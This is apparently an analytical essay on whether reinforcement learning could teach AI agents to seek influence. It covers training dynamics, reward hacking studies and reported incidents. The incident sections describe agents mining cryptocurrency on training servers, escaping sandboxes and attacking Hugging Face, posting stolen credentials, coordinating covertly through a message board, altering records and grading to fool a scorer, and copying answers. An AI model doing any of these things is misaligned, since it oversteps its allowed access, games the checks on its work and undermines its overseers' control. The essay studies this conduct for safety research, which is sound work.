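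The games were tiny, the training was short, and none of the trained strategies involved gaining influence. If each of the 200 training epochs used a single batch, a run contained about 12,800 attempts, compared with 5.3 million in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A longer run might have sampled the lap, but by then the loop could have become so dominant that one success would change little.

One of the untrained models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, did face a choice related to influence, in a game that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off. It got nearly the highest possible hidden score, and its written reasoning showed that this was because it had mistaken the tile that could interrupt it for an item to collect, and walked into it. A model that understood the tile might have behaved differently. Similarly, a model that has never sought influence because it hasn't yet found out what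 influence is good for may behave differently once it does.

Whether narrow exploration makes influence-seeking less likely therefore depends on what a model tries first. Suppose an agent can't open a file it needs. If it first asks the owner for access and that works, training will strengthen asking, and the agent may never find out how much it could do with administrator rights. Training will instead strengthen giving itself those rights if the agent tries that first and it works, and the agent may then never learn to ask.

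## How influence-seeking could arise without wide exploration

Pretraining text may influence whether an agent asks for access first or simply takes it. The text contains many examples of people and machines taking what they want, so a model may not have to discover the idea through exploration. If the model acts on the idea even occasionally, training could make that behavior common. What the model learns on narrow tasks could also change how it behaves in situations that never came up in training.

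### Knowing about power without trying it

Several writers on the forum LessWrong discussed an imaginary AI agent whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it makes her smile. One of them argued that a pretrained model wouldn't need any exploration to predict that it would get more reward by pressing the button itself than by doing what people want. The writer said that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would already give that answer if asked.

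Another writer replied that being able to predict this fact doesn't give the model a motive. Similarly, people know that their brains have reward centres, but most don't care mainly about stimulating them.

The first writer then described how the knowledge could turn into behaviour. The model's training data includes stories about AI systems told to make people smile, and the model sometimes treats its own situation as one of those stories. It continues the story in the usual way, by going for the button. That earns a lot of reward, so training strengthens whatever produced the action. On this account, the model isn't seeking reward at the start, and only has to produce the action now and then as a guess about what an AI in its position would do.

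The reply is right that knowledge isn't motivation, but the argument from limited exploration works only if the model samples the behaviour very rarely. Knowledge can make the behaviour more common even if the model doesn't want anything. A diner who thinks a restaurant is worth 0.05 won't go there even with a novelty bonus, but she might after reading a good review. Suppose a model treats its situation as such a story in one rollout in 10,000, and follows the story through to the forbidden action in a tenth of those. The action then has a probability of one in 100,000 per rollout, so a run with as many rollouts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would contain about 53 examples if every rollout offered the opportunity.

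Those figures are invented, and the true ones could be far lower. Human writers also condemn people who seize power, and developers usually train a model to play a helpful assistant before the heaviest reinforcement learning. A model that predicts a helpful assistant would leave the button alone will seldom press it.

The first writer also suggested that reinforcement learning on top of text prediction might mainly teach a model which people to imitate. This is close to Byrnes's view that later training mostly selects among patterns the model already has. The model's behavior in new situations would then depend more on the people it imitated than on the task. For example, if a simulated business rewarded the model for bargaining like a ruthless executive, the model might also pick up the executive's interest in controlling the board.

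### How fast a rare pattern grows

*Physics of RL* asks when a pattern that starts out rare will take over. It divides rollouts into two kinds. In a reward-seeking rollout, the model reasons about how to get a high score and acts accordingly. In any other rollout, it relies on habits that suit the particular task. If *p* is the probability of a reward-seeking rollout, the average reward in an environment is:

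R = p·s + (1 − p)·l

Here *s* is the average reward of the reward-seeking rollouts and *l* is the average reward of the others, which the author calls the *local skill*. The outcome depends on four things:

- The *initial probability* is the value of *p* when training starts.
- The *skill gap* is *s* − *l*. If it is positive, reward-seeking rollouts score better and *p* rises.
- *Learnability* is how quickly each skill improves. A skill improves faster the more often the model samples rollouts that use it.
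- *Transfer* is how much training in one environment changes *p* and the two skills in other environments.

Reward-seeking can win in a single environment if it starts with an advantage and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also win without an initial advantage if the model gets better at it fast enough.

The author picked reward-seeking because it should help a capable model in nearly any environment, but says the same mathematics could describe power-seeking that increases reward in enough of the training. Influence-seeking often won't meet that condition. For example, the agent that wasted repair time collecting passwords it didn't need has a negative skill gap.

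To see how quickly a rare pattern can spread, suppose the two skills stay fixed and differ by Δ. The model's tendency towards the pattern is a number *z*, and a standard curve converts it into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Under *replicator dynamics*, an equation that biologists use to describe how successful types spread through a population, *z* rises steadily at a rate of *η*Δ, where *η* is the learning rate. The probability then grows at the rate:

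p′ = ηΔp(1 − p)

An ordinary gradient step, the kind of update on which most reinforcement learning of language models is based, gives a different result:

p′ = ηΔp²(1 − p)²

The extra factor of *p* arises because the model rarely samples a rare pattern, so it rarely learns from one. The table shows how long each rule takes to bring a pattern to 50 per cent, in units of 1/(*η*Δ).

| Starting probability | Replicator rule | Ordinary gradient |
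|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 108 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 10,017 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 1,000,027 |

Starting out rare hardly slows a pattern's spread under the replicator rule. But a pattern that starts at one in a million takes about 72,000 times as long to become common under the ordinary gradient as it would under the replicator rule, and that could easily be longer than any real training run.

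*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows how this slowness can hurt a learner. In its example, a player wins by matching an opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails after that. A learner that follows the ordinary gradient comes to play heads almost every time, so after the switch it is slow to raise the tiny probability of tails. When Hennes and colleagues added a third option that always lost, this learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of an algorithm closely related to the replicator rule stayed constant.

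GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group, which speeds up learning a little. Suppose only one strategy works, and the model samples it with a small probability *p*. In groups of eight, a lone success gives a push of 0.33 and occurs in a fraction of about 8*p* of the groups. The average push is therefore about 2.6*p*, compared with *p* for the ordinary gradient. A factor of 2.6 makes little difference to a wait of a million units.

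This is good support for the argument from limited exploration. A model can't learn from a strategy it never samples, and even if it samples a strategy that earns reward, the strategy's probability may grow too slowly to matter. But the formulas treat the strategy as a separate option with its own adjustable number, whereas in a real network, training on other things can also raise its probability.

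### When several strategies work

The growth rule also matters when two strategies earn the same reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified model that mixes several fixed policies, where training adjusts only how often it uses each one. The paper proves that under the ordinary gradient, policies that score below the best die out. If two policies tie for the best score, the one that started out more common keeps pulling further ahead. Under the replicator rule, the ratio between them stays the same.

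Suppose an agent gets a file by asking the file's owner in 6 per cent of attempts, gets it by giving itself access in 4 per cent, and fails in the other 90 per cent. Training continues until only 1 per cent of attempts fail. Under the replicator rule, the agent will then ask about 59 per cent of the time and give itself access about 40 per cent of the time. Under the ordinary gradient, it will ask about 91 per cent of the time and give itself access about 8 per cent of the time. If the two starting rates were swapped, the final rates would be swapped too, and the agent would usually give itself access.

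Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" learning and shows how luck can affect it. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting point affects its later training, simulated runs in which two equally good strategies began with equal probabilities. Whichever strategy the model happened to sample more in the first few steps tended to become more likely from then on. The runs differed more from one another when each update was large and used only a few rollouts.

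A rare strategy is more likely to be learned if it earns more than the common one. In another of Geodesic's simulations, a model can solve 80 per cent of its tasks honestly and also has a hack that always works. If the hack starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest method first. After that, only the hack can raise its reward above 80 per cent, and the model learns it with enough further training. A low starting probability therefore delays the hack in this simulation but does not prevent it. When each update used only a few rollouts, some runs learned the hack early even from starting points that looked safe on average.

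So a low starting probability gives lasting protection against strategies that get the same reward as harmless ones, but only temporary protection against strategies that get more. How long the temporary protection lasts depends on how rare the strategy is, how much more reward it gets, and how long developers train. Geodesic cautions that its simulations don't prove that language models behave this way.

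### Why varied training could help a rare pattern

The model may learn the local skill, closing the skill gap, before a rare pattern has spread. The main hypothesis of *Physics of RL* is that more varied training helps the rare pattern spread in time. Each environment's tricks are of little use elsewhere, but a habit of asking what the grader rewards could help in all of them. Every environment that rewards the habit then makes it more common in the others, while the model has to learn the local skills from scratch each time.

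A simplified version of the race shows how this works. Suppose reward-seeking starts with an advantage of 0.4 in every environment, and the advantage shrinks steadily to zero over ten units of training as the model learns the local tricks. With *η* equal to 1, a single environment adds 2 to *z* under the replicator rule. That raises a starting probability of one in 1,000 to about 0.7 per cent, where it stops. Now suppose several environments train the model in parallel, the local tricks don't transfer at all, and the habit transfers completely, so that the pushes from all the environments add up. These are the numbers of environments that would bring the habit above 50 per cent:

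| Starting probability | Replicator rule | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 4 | 507 |
| One in a million | 7 | About 500,000 |

Under either rule, variety can make up for a small starting probability, but the replicator rule requires far less of it. *Physics of RL* plotted the number of environments required in its simulations against the starting probability, on logarithmic scales, and found a roughly straight line. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability therefore multiplied the requirement by about the same factor. The ordinary gradient gives the same pattern here, whereas under the replicator rule each tenfold drop adds only one or two environments.

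Some more realistic simulations let the environments differ, with more transfer between similar ones. The result held as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills. The absolute numbers of environments mean little, because the author rescaled the simulations to make them comparable.

The assumption about transfer is doubtful. A comment on the post points out that arithmetic also carries over to many environments without being reward-seeking, and a reply adds that the same is probably true of most of the abstract reasoning that developers want. If variety strengthens careful reading and planning as much as it strengthens the habit, the skill gap may close before the habit is established. Another objection in the comments is that the model leaves out the resources a skill takes up. A general habit that replaced thousands of separate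 tricks would take up few resources, so training might favour it. But if the habit worked only on top of those tricks, it would take up additional resources.

The author also lists as weaknesses the model's assumptions that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help reward-seeking rollouts at all, that transfer from different environments simply adds up, and that every rollout is clearly of one kind or the other. The author thinks testing these assumptions on existing training runs would be "hopelessly difficult", and instead proposes fine-tuning small language models with a known starting probability and skill gap, then checking whether training follows the predicted curves. Nobody has yet reported such a test.

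There is some evidence that this pattern occurs. The author says that reward-seeking reasoning emerged unintentionally in models examined for a 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI study of scheming. One reason for building the toy model was to find out whether that reasoning came from a peculiarity of the training or from something more general. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasons at great length about what its environment is really testing, particularly when reward comes up. The model speculates in so many layers about what the testers would want it to think they want that its reasoning fits almost any interpretation. This makes it hard to tell whether the model values reward for its own sake, as a reward-seeker does, or as a means to something else, as an influence-seeker does.

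### Changing behaviour that training never samples

Influence-seeking could also arise by a third route, which needs no influence-seeking rollouts. Barzdukas and colleagues clearly demonstrated how training on one kind of task can change behaviour on another. They took Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, and trained it by imitation to respond to school science questions as one of two characters. Each question had the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions, and Bob did the reverse. After this stage, the model played each character about half the time.

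The researchers then ran GRPO on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model learned to be Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions, although the two sets were identical apart from the label. Accuracy on B questions fell because Alice refused them and the reward had made Alice more common. The model saw no B questions during the reinforcement learning, so it never sampled a refusal to answer one in that stage.

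The effect didn't depend on the size of the model or on artificial labels. A version of Gemma with 27 billion parameters went from 46 to 92 per cent on the A questions and from 44 per cent to zero on the B questions. In another test, the researchers used reading comprehension and science questions instead of labelled ones. Training on reading roughly doubled the model's accuracy on reading and reduced its accuracy on science to zero.

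In a further experiment, the researchers labelled questions with years and trained a model to act as one of three characters, who stopped answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026. These characters made up 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the examples, respectively. Reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 then improved the model's answers for that year, but it still did badly on 2026. The last two characters answer 2025 questions equally well, so reward couldn't favour either one. The result is what one would expect if the model adopted the one that was more common in the examples.

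An influence-seeker that behaved well throughout training would likewise get the same reward as a model that was simply helpful. If influence-seekers began as the rarer type, training could make them rarer still. However, Barzdukas and colleagues put the characters into the model deliberately and call their set-up artificial. Their experiments show that reinforcement learning can spread a package of behaviours by rewarding one part of it, but they can't show whether pretraining creates packages that combine ordinary competence with a desire for influence.

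### From exploiting loopholes to wider misbehaviour

Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking comes closer to real training because it used coding environments from the training of Anthropic's own models. The researchers chose environments where a model could pass the tests without doing the work, for example by ending the program early in a way that made the tests appear to have passed. The model learned to use such tricks, and it then misbehaved in situations unrelated to the tests. It reasoned about deceiving its developers and went along with requests from malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own study, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases.

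The researchers taught the model the tricks beforehand, either by continuing pretraining on synthetic documents that described them or by mentioning them in the prompt, so the model didn't discover them through exploration. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often an ordinary model would sample such behaviour. It does provide evidence about the other two questions, because reward strengthened the hacking once the model knew about it, and the effects spread well beyond the rewarded behaviour. Supplying the knowledge is also somewhat realistic, since a later model could read about the same tricks on the internet, including in reports about this study.

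The spread was much narrower in the four games described in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*. Models learned to behave safely only when a situation looked like a test, to claim that their answers were correct when they weren't, to copy text that an automatic metric would score highly, and to alter a score field that they could edit. These strategies transferred to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". They also passed from a capable model to other models trained on its answers. In several cases, a strategy was harder to remove if a model had learned it by reinforcement rather than by imitation.

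Altering a score field is the exploit most like influence-seeking, because the model takes control of part of its own evaluation. But it gains only a better score from that control, and the limited transfer is some reason to doubt that it would learn from one such game to collect editing rights wherever it could.

The two studies may have had different results because the models associated the exploits with different kinds of behaviour. In human writing, people who knowingly cheat on a test of their work often deceive others in different ways too, so learning to cheat may make a model more like such people in general. Copying a phrase to raise an automatic score is less closely associated with other deception. Anthropic's researchers found evidence for this explanation when they changed the training prompt to say that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still learned the exploits,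 but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

A model may also learn about loopholes before it exploits them. Researchers who trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests describe a capability they call "proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation" (PRIME). A model with PRIME can judge whether a program is correct, predict whether it will pass the tests anyway, and reason about how to use the difference. The researchers measured PRIME by reading the model's written reasoning, asking it direct questions, and looking for corresponding patterns in its internal activity.

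The capability developed before hacking became frequent. While visible hacking was still rare, the capability's level predicted when sustained hacking would start and how severe it would be. When the researchers changed how they evaluated programs, the model shifted its focus to whichever loophole still earned reward. When they rewarded real correctness instead, open hacking declined but the capability remained. Removing the corresponding patterns from the model's internal activity reduced hacking, which suggests that the capability helps cause it.

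This weakens the case for relying on counts of bad rollouts. A count near zero can mean that the model lacks the understanding needed to exploit its tests, or that it has that understanding but has had little reason so far to use it. The same could hold for influence, since a model might learn the uses of administrator rights from tasks in which it never takes any. Versions of the model with more of the capability also misbehaved more on unrelated tasks, but this is a correlation, and the capability is still a kind of knowledge. The reply in the LessWrong exchange applies here too, because a security tester needs the same understanding to close loopholes.

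### Exploring motives as well as actions

The effect of Anthropic's changed prompt is easier to explain if, as some safety researchers claim, training explores motives as well as actions. By a *motive* they mean a feature inside the model that helps determine its behaviour across many situations, whether or not the model feels anything. On their view, each rollout contains an action and some reason for it. The score depends on the action, but training strengthens whatever inside the model produced the action, including the reason.

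An agent might fix a bug because it wants to help the user, because it wants a high score, or because a good record will get it more access later. If all three motives produce the same code, training cannot directly select for the first.

Geodesic illustrates the consequence with a simulation of three patterns of thought. One usually fails at the task. The other two usually succeed, but one of them leads to bad behavior outside training. The researchers ran the simulation from several starting points that differed only in how common each successful pattern was. Success rose identically in every run, so nobody could have told the runs apart by their scores. Outside training, the model behaved well only if the good pattern had started out more common than the bad one.

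This complicates the argument's claim that training samples actions close to the pretrained model's. Even if the actions stay close, the motives behind them may vary a great deal, because very different motives can produce nearly identical text. But the motives also come from pretraining. If a wish for influence rarely motivates a pretrained model's good work, it starts at the same disadvantage as any other rare pattern. Which of these matters more depends on the mix of motives before training, which nobody knows how to measure reliably.

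Developers have strong commercial reasons to make models explore a wider range of actions, since that can produce more capable models. They have less reason to care about the motives behind a successful action. Methods that reward variety might therefore also widen the range of motives without anyone checking. A model that understands its own training might also influence what it explores, and so what it learns.

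Other experiments fit the claim that reasons matter. For example, models trained to write insecure code often became harmful in other ways, but this harmful behavior largely disappeared when the training examples presented the code as educational. Training only on correct answers can still increase reward hacking if the reasoning behind them focuses on exploits.

None of these results cleanly separates motives from actions. "Motive" may only be a label for patterns in what a model does. Even if the label is useful, a model could learn to give kind reasons for its behaviour while something else drives it, as people do when they rationalize. A cleaner experiment would train copies of a model on the same actions with the same rewards and vary only the reasons for the actions. Researchers could then give each copy access that its task didn't require and see which ones used it.

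## What agents have reached for in training and testing

Several agents have taken access that their tasks didn't require, even though nobody had set up an experiment to tempt them. We can ask the same four questions about each case. Did it happen in training, where scores change the model, or in testing, where they normally don't? How often did the model sample the act? Did the act earn reward? Was it useful for one task or for many goals?

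### Mining cryptocurrency on the training servers

The case that looks most like broad influence-seeking comes from Alibaba, which trained a model called ROME to write software and do other long tasks with tools. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, the company's firewall flagged a burst of forbidden traffic from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to probe the internal network, and some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several runs, and they coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. The team found from the logs that the agent had started these actions itself.

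In the most striking instance, the agent opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone control the server remotely. The team also found that computing power meant for training was being used to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked for either, and the task didn't require them.

Money, computing power and outside access are useful for almost any goal, so what the agent obtained fits the definition of influence. It is harder to tell whether the agent sought these things because they are useful. The team calls the acts "instrumental side effects" of tool use under RL optimization. But an instrumental act serves some further goal, and if these acts didn't serve the task, it isn't clear what goal they served. The team doesn't quote any of the agent's reasoning in its account of the incident. The agent may have been gathering resources for later use. Or it may have been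 continuing a familiar pattern. People who break into cloud servers often install mining software, and pretraining text presumably includes many descriptions of such break-ins.

The stage of training is unclear too. The team says the behaviour arose "during iterative RL optimization" and matched the alerts to records from reinforcement learning. But the account appears in a section on preparing training data, and it begins with the team generating example attempts, which they collected from several language models, not just ROME. So ROME may have done the mining partway through its reinforcement learning, or another model may have done it while producing examples for ROME to imitate. In the second case, ROME's own reinforcement learning can't have caused it.

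Nothing in the account suggests that mining earned reward. The team chose reinforcement learning tasks whose outcomes it could check by running tests, and mining coins doesn't help a program pass them. Mining might have got credit by chance in attempts that passed, like the joke in the earlier example, but that wouldn't make it steadily more common.

The team gives no rate either. ROME's training used more than a million recorded attempts. An act with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear about ten times in a million attempts, enough to trigger occasional firewall alerts. Such acts could also have been much more common, since a firewall monitors only network traffic and would have missed an agent saving a password for later use.

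After the incident, the team built scenarios containing security traps and generated examples of agents handling them safely, to use in later fine-tuning. Training on these examples may well make behaviour like that in the incident rarer, whether or not reward contributed to it.

### Notes between agents in training

In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI gives a more detailed history of a case that began in training. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files stored online. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. The agent kept looking for a way to do it, and tried to get online through an internal store of software packages, one of the few things it could reach. It failed, but happened to leave a file in the store.

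Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that some other agent might have a copy, and left a note in the store asking for one. Other agents soon found these notes and began leaving their own, and the store became a message board. They could use it without breaking in, because OpenAI had given them all the same login for installing software. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to get onto the internet.

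These agents tried to get missing files, internet access and each other's help, all to help with the task they were working on. This is narrow influence-seeking, and it happened during training, where reward could have strengthened it. OpenAI's chronology of the May runs doesn't give the scores for these attempts.

The earlier point that a forbidden route earns nothing extra applies only when an honest route also earns full marks, and the impossible tasks had no honest route. Suppose a task depends on a missing file, and only one agent in a group gets the file and succeeds, by using the message board. An algorithm like GRPO would then strongly reinforce everything that agent did.

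The earlier arithmetic of rare behaviour applies only to independent rollouts, but with a message board, a note left by one agent changes what later agents encounter. Suppose only one agent in 10,000 would think of leaving a note, and 20,000 agents are running. There is an 86 per cent chance that at least one leaves a note. Any agent that then looks in the same place finds the idea without having to think of it. Like the penguins that wait for another bird to enter the water first, these agents can benefit from exploration they didn't do. The behaviour can spread through a training run before the algorithm has updated the model.

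### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with an evaluation called ExploitGym, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

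OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The board's users were therefore at most about a tenth of the agents, and perhaps only a few per cent. Most of them joined something that others had started, so this share can't be used to estimate how often an agent would do this alone.

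Closing off one opportunity did not stop the behaviour. In an earlier round of the same evaluation, agents had taken control of the package store, and their activity eventually made it fail. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the weak points it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave each other notes. A behaviour that returns this quickly is not a one-in-a-million accident, at least for these models on these tasks.

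The agents were mostly trying to get a passing score. As in May, many had tasks that were impossible by mistake. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the data that counted as proof of success on any task. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts too and reject proof obtained in the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it, including altering the software they were supposed to attack, their own records, and the grading process.

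Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI reports that the agents thought Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. On either account, the agents were trying to score well. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to get around, so the proof the agents already had would have been enough.

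An evaluation score doesn't normally update the model, so an attack made during an evaluation isn't reinforced. Training must still have left the models with a tendency to act this way. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and the unintended internet access existed, which may help explain the tendency. Redwood Research estimates that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity.

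One would expect this if training had rewarded the prototype for using the board, but also if OpenAI had run many more agents on the prototype, or if the prototype was less willing to give up. OpenAI calls the prototype a "highly-persistent" model. Persistence is useful on hard tasks, so training could have rewarded persistence thousands of times without ever rewarding a break-in.

### One score or something wider

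Redwood Research distinguishes reward-seekers from influence-seekers, and most of what these agents did looks like reward-seeking, because they were trying to pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, which fits agents that pursued the score at the expense of the work it was supposed to measure.

Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to explain as a wish to pass their own tests. On 10 July, an agent found 14 sets of login details for Hugging Face accounts, checked that they worked and posted them on the board, where other agents could use them. Agents also looked for tricks that would work on every task, not just their own. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that started the board handed its work to a successor with more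 computing power when its budget was running out. The successor became a manager and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the successor.

Authority over hundreds of other agents has many uses, and so do login details that work for anyone. The agents used them only to beat the scorer, though they did so on behalf of many agents with different tasks. Their behavior falls between narrow and broad influence-seeking. The agent that posted the login details was collecting things that others might need, but nothing suggests it wanted them for anything beyond the evaluation.

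The cooperation also bears on the claim that a short reward period discourages long-term plans. An agent trained only on its own score gains nothing from work that someone else finishes after its run ends. Yet some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. This was partly because some of the volunteers had little to lose, since they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. They may also have been acting as people on a team would, because their training text included a great deal about teams. Or the model may have learned from its training in May that shared notes are useful.

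Choosing between these explanations would require a close look at the earlier training runs, which were outside the scope of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of the attack. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read, so they had AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, do much of the reading. They could say a good deal about what the agents under investigation wanted in July, but not about what those agents had learned from reward before then.

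### Copied code and a stolen key

Other developers have reported much smaller shortcuts. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a team largely from Microsoft, describes training a 9-billion-parameter model to fix bugs deliberately added to real programs. During training, agents looked for the original, correct code instead of working out the repair. Some found it in the project's history, and others downloaded it.

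Here reward probably did strengthen copying. A test program scored each repair, and the original code should normally pass. The researchers had also included about 1,000 tasks that the model had failed four times out of four, and on these a copied answer may have been the only success in its group of attempts. But He and colleagues don't report how often agents copied or how those attempts scored. They hid the project history and blocked most network access, so the shortcut was no longer available.

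The agents used in-episode exploration to find an answer, much as a good programmer would search a project's history for clues. The code they took was useful for only one repair, but a general habit of searching for answers could carry over to other tasks. Some experiments have found that learning to cheat on tests leads to wider misbehaviour.

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, trained models of similar size to do tasks by typing commands into a computer. After training, they lightly checked one model's attempts on a standard test and found two clear shortcuts. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher by analysing it, but it read the secret key out of the program. In its written reasoning, the agent called this cheating, then noted that the instructions didn't forbid it, and it submitted the answer. In the other, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was meant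 to process, so it made placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand.

Both attempts scored zero. The test has about 90 tasks and the researchers ran each one three times, so the two cases are a little under 1 per cent of attempts, though a more thorough check might have found others. Ivison and colleagues leave open how far their training caused this behaviour. The agents again sought something narrow, since the key opened one cipher and the placeholder files had no other use.

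Their training tasks offer some indirect evidence about reward. Before the final training run, they had another language model inspect all 14,601 generated tasks. It judged that 76 per cent had checks too weak to ensure that the agent had done the work, and that 11 per cent gave away the answer. The researchers repaired most of these tasks and dropped those they couldn't use. A model trained on the unrepaired tasks improved from 49.4 to 59.8 per cent on one test, while a model trained on the repaired set reached 65.6 per cent.

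Ivison and colleagues think the repairs helped by making the model less likely to rely on shortcuts. That is plausible, but the researchers measured final scores, not how often the model took shortcuts. The repairs could also have helped by making the tasks clearer or harder. Even if weak checks did reward shortcuts, leaving a job half done is very different from gathering resources.

### Sampling and selection

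| Case | Training or testing | Did the act earn reward? | What was it useful for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Unclear | No evidence that it did | Many goals |
| OpenAI, May | Training | Unknown | The current task, and other agents' tasks |
| Hugging Face, July | Testing | No, since scores didn't update the model | Passing one evaluation, for many agents |
| Agent Lightning | Training | Probably | One task |
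| TMAX | Testing | No, both attempts scored zero | One task |

Language-model agents do sample acts that gain them access, computing power, login details and help from other agents. This counts against any version of the argument from limited exploration that relies on such acts being too strange for a model to try. Most of the individual steps were ordinary, such as searching for a file or leaving a note, but the agents took them in unusual places.

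The published cases can't show how often this happens, because developers publish the incidents that they notice and consider important. The rate probably also depends on the task. In several of these cases, the agent had no honest way to finish. A model that behaves well on solvable tasks may look for forbidden ways to finish an impossible one, and tests that include only solvable tasks would miss this.

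Whether reward selects for broad influence-seeking is unknown. Copying code, the one act that probably earned reward, was among the narrowest. ROME's developers reported the taking of the most widely useful resources, but no evidence shows that this earned reward. None of the developers has documented a habit of gathering resources that grew because it was rewarded. Such a habit could have formed in OpenAI's prototype, since reward could have strengthened use of the message board for weeks before the attack.

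OpenAI could test this with records it may already have. For each task in the May runs, it could compare the scores of attempts that used the board with those of attempts that didn't, and check whether agents with the same opportunity used it more as training went on. It could then give versions of the model from before and after May access to a message board and tasks they could solve without it. If the later version used the board more, training would have taught it something broader than how to find a missing file.
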